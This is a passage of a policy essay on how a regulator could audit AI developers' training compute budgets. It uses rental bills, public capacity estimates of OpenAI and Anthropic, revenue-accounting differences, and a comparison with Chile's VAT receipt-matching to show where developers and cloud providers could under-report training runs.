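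The uncertainty is much greater if the regulator knows only how much money A spent. Epoch AI's prices for renting an H100 range from about $3 an hour in 2023 to $1.30 on longer contracts in August 2025. The same $86 million would buy about 29 million chip-hours at the higher price and 66 million at the lower. With utilisation between 30% and 50%, the charge could be anywhere from 3.1 to 12.0. The regulator should therefore require bills that list the hours and the type of chip.

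It should also publish the speed to use for each type of chip. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. At the speed used in the example, those chips would perform nearly 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so Heim and colleagues presumably assumed a much slower speed. Two auditors who agreed on the hours and the utilisation but used different speeds could therefore reach totals more than 50% apart.

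A bill also doesn't prove that the customer used the chips, since contracts like Anthropic's with Amazon require the customer to pay whether or not it uses them. If A left its rented chips idle for 30 of the 90 days, it would still owe $86 million, for a run of about 4.1.

When a developer doesn't provide measurements, it would be safer for the regulator to assume a utilisation near the highest that developers achieve and let the developer prove a lower one. If the regulator assumed 40%, developers that ran their chips at 30% would send in their logs and those that reached 50% would not, so the accounts would understate the total.

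Developers would still have to estimate some of their compute, for example where a counter failed. Casper and colleagues would allow reasonable estimates if developers explained them in an itemised report that auditors could check, and they suggest that regulators publish tolerable margins of error. With a 5% margin, a developer could underreport its compute by about 5%. To prevent that, the regulator could charge for the highest amount within the margin.

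### Estimates from public figures

Epoch AI's September 2026 estimates show how closely an outsider can estimate computing capacity without the companies' internal records. Epoch calculated OpenAI's capacity in two ways. One starts from the electrical power OpenAI said it was using, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and converts it into a number of chips using Nvidia's sales of each chip model. The other starts from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, $16.3 billion in 2025, estimates the rate of spending at the end of the year and divides that rate by rental prices.

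| OpenAI's capacity, in H100-equivalents | From power (90% interval) | From spending (90% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2024 | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) |
| End of 2025 | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) |

The two central estimates for 2025 differ by 6%, but those for 2024 differ by about a third, so the agreement for 2025 may be partly luck. Epoch prefers the power method because OpenAI disclosed the power figures itself and the spending method needs more assumptions. Even so, the interval for 2025 runs from 28% below the central estimate to 26% above it. A's account of 12.2 is 22% over its budget, so an outside estimate with errors that large couldn't establish that A had exceeded its limit.

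The figures for Anthropic are harder to reconcile. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, about 42% as much as OpenAI, yet its power capacity at the end of the year was about 75% of OpenAI's. The power figure comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, so Epoch treats it as possibly biased and allows for a larger error.

Epoch suggests several causes, one of which is that Anthropic's capacity may have grown mostly late in the year. A year-end power figure would then include machines that Anthropic had paid for only briefly. Its costs for the first half of 2025 lend this some support. They were $2.33 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). If that figure and the $6.8 billion cover the same costs, Anthropic spent almost twice as much in the second half as in the first.

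Anthropic may also pay less for computing because it relies heavily on Amazon's and Google's own chips. Price is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since Anthropic would have had to pay roughly 40% less than OpenAI for the same computing speed. Chip efficiency may also contribute, because Amazon's Trainium2 chips do less work per watt than Nvidia's newest ones. After allowing for this, Epoch puts Anthropic's capacity at 1.19 million H100-equivalents, or 68% of OpenAI's, so efficiency accounts for only a small part of the difference. Finally, the power and spending figures may cover different things. Outsiders can only guess at these explanations, but a regulator with the contracts could check each one.

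Looking at data centres helps only if somebody knows who uses them. Epoch estimates that Amazon's Rainier campus in Indiana had about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and presumes that Anthropic was its only or main user. Epoch is less sure who uses a site in Mississippi with another 200,000, which at least one industry analyst links to Anthropic.

Estimates are even less precise for a laboratory inside a larger company, because it doesn't receive a cloud bill. Epoch estimates that Google DeepMind had between 1.01 and 2.55 million H100-equivalents. The range is wide mainly because Google doesn't publish how much of its capacity the laboratory receives. A single budget for all of Google would make the laboratory's share less important, but the regulator would still have to separate Google's training from its other work.

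Published accounts don't show how much of a company's computing is training. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware calculates that at most 27% of this went to serving paying customers and at least 66% to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. The second figure therefore includes ordinary internal use of a finished model, which a training budget would leave out. Anthropic says it runs its computing capacity as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and it doesn't disclose how it divides the cost.

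### One sale in two sets of accounts

Companies can also record the same kind of transaction differently without breaking any rules. When a cloud company sells access to another company's AI model, accountants treat one of the two as the principal, meaning the one that controls the sale and is responsible for delivering the service, and the other as its agent. Anthropic considers itself the principal when Amazon, Google or Microsoft sells access to Claude. OpenAI considers Microsoft the principal for sales through Microsoft's cloud, according to The Decoder.

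This is why Anthropic counts all the revenue from such sales and records the partner's cut as an expense, while OpenAI has counted only its own share. Both methods comply with US accounting rules. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, says in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions.

Estimates of how much Anthropic's revenue would fall if it counted only its own share vary widely. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios it would fall by 6–10%, while OpenAI put the reduction at about a quarter. Epoch thinks OpenAI may have subtracted the cost of the computing as well as the partners' share.

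Computing costs are divided the same way. Anthropic pays for the machines that run Claude on its partners' clouds, while OpenAI did not pay for the machines Microsoft used to host its models. OpenAI stopped receiving a share of the revenue from models that Microsoft hosts after the two companies renegotiated their partnership in April 2026.

Serving users isn't training, but how it is recorded matters if an auditor calculates training compute by subtracting all other uses from the total. Suppose A's own and rented chips performed 15.0 units of compute in a year, 12.2 for training and 2.8 for serving users. P used another 3.0 to run A's models for P's customers, on machines P paid for. If A reports 5.8 for all serving of its models and the auditor subtracts that from 15.0, A appears to have used only 9.2 for training and passes the audit.

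The total and the amount subtracted must therefore cover the same machines. The budget law should set one rule for every company and base it on the work the chips did, regardless of which company records the revenue. Otherwise the same problem could arise with training, when P's customers pay to adapt A's model on P's cloud. Each company could call the other the principal, and neither would report the work.

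### Matching two companies' returns

Tax authorities deal with a similar problem by comparing the records of buyers and sellers. In Chile, a firm pays value-added tax (VAT) of 19% on the difference between its sales and its purchases. If a mill sells flour to a bakery for 100 pesos, the mill owes 19 pesos on the sale, and the bakery deducts 19 pesos from its own tax. The mill would gain by hiding the sale, but the bakery wants a receipt. A shopper who buys the bread has nothing to deduct, so they have little reason to ask for a receipt.

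*No Taxation without Information* (Pomeranz, 2015) tested whether these opposed interests reduce evasion. In the larger of two experiments, the Chilean tax authority randomly chose about 102,000 of 445,734 firms and sent them a letter warning that irregularities could lead to an audit. The median payment rose by 7.6% over the next four months compared with firms that got no letter.

The increase came mainly from sales to consumers. Among firms that sold to both consumers and businesses, the letter made a firm 1.33 percentage points more likely to declare higher consumer sales than a year earlier. For sales to businesses, the increase was 0.12 points and not statistically significant. Pomeranz concludes that firms had already been more honest about sales that a buyer also recorded. This conclusion assumes that no other difference between the two kinds of sale affects how firms respond to a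 warning.

The other experiment tested how an audit warning affects a firm's trading partners. The tax authority picked 5,600 very small firms that it suspected of evasion and warned a random half of them that an audit was coming. It audited only about 27% of the 5,600, partly because of an earthquake, and used the audited firms' books to identify 2,829 suppliers and clients. The warning made a firm's suppliers 4.28 percentage points more likely to declare more VAT than a year earlier, but had no significant effect on its clients. This fits the theory, because a firm that expects an audit wants proper receipts, and its suppliers then have to declare those sales.

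Pomeranz warns that calling the tax "self-enforcing" is misleading. Most firms kept their records in handwritten books that the authority saw only during an audit, so the records deterred evasion only if firms thought somebody might check them. A compute regulator could check more thoroughly because there are so few large runs. It could require A and P to file separate returns for each run, listing the final customer, the dates, the type of chip, the hours and the total FLOP. It could then compare every pair of returns.

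### Where A's and P's interests conflict

Matching seller and buyer records works in the middle of the VAT chain because a higher declared price increases both the tax the seller owes and the credit the buyer can claim. Most of the charging rules don't give the cloud provider and the customer similarly opposed interests in the reported size of a training run.

| Rule | What A wants the returns to show | What P wants the returns to show |
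| --- | --- | --- |
| Customer rule | A small run | Nothing in particular |
| Provider rule | Nothing in particular, unless P passes on the cost | A small run |
| Double-charge rule | A small run | A small run |
| Split rule | A small run, with most of it charged to P | A small run, with most of it charged to A |
| Default charge to P until A accepts it | A small charge to A | A large charge to A |

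Under the double-charge rule, or a split rule with fixed shares, A and P both gain by agreeing on a falsely low total, so matching returns would prove very little. If they negotiate the shares, they may disagree about how to divide the charge, but both still want a low total. Under the customer rule, P may go along with A's figure to keep A's business.

The default-charge rule comes closest to VAT because every unit that A accepts comes off P's account, which gives the two opposing interests. But both would benefit from understating the utilisation, so the regulator would have to start with the chips' maximum output and make P justify any reduction. Their interests also stop conflicting if A has plenty of allowance to spare. A shell company that accepts a charge on A's behalf has no reason to care whether the record is accurate, much as a shopper who has no use for a receipt has no reason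 to ask for one.

The rental contract creates a more useful conflict, because P wants payment for every chip-hour and A doesn't want to pay for hours it didn't get. The hours in their returns should therefore be fairly reliable under any of the rules, unless A and P agree to report fewer hours at a higher price. They could describe the $86 million rental as 28.8 million chip-hours at $3 instead of 43.2 million at $2. At 40% utilisation, the run would then appear to be 4.1, and A's account under the customer rule would fall from 12.2 to 10.1. The payment doesn't depend on utilisation or the job's purpose, so the contract gives no similar reason to trust what they report about those. If P also owns shares in A, as Amazon and Google do in Anthropic, it has a further reason to help A.

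The regulator could compare P's reported hours with its electricity bill, since the power company wants payment for every unit it supplies. Epoch's figures suggest that an H100 and its share of the server equipment draw about 1.45 kilowatts. At that rate, 43.2 million chip-hours would take about 63 gigawatt-hours and 28.8 million would take about 42, not counting cooling, and a gap that large would be hard to explain. But a chip's power use doesn't rise in proportion to the work it does, so the bill would be a poor guide to whether the chips had run at 30% or 40% of their peak speed. An inspector would need to read the counters on the chips or A's training logs to determine that.
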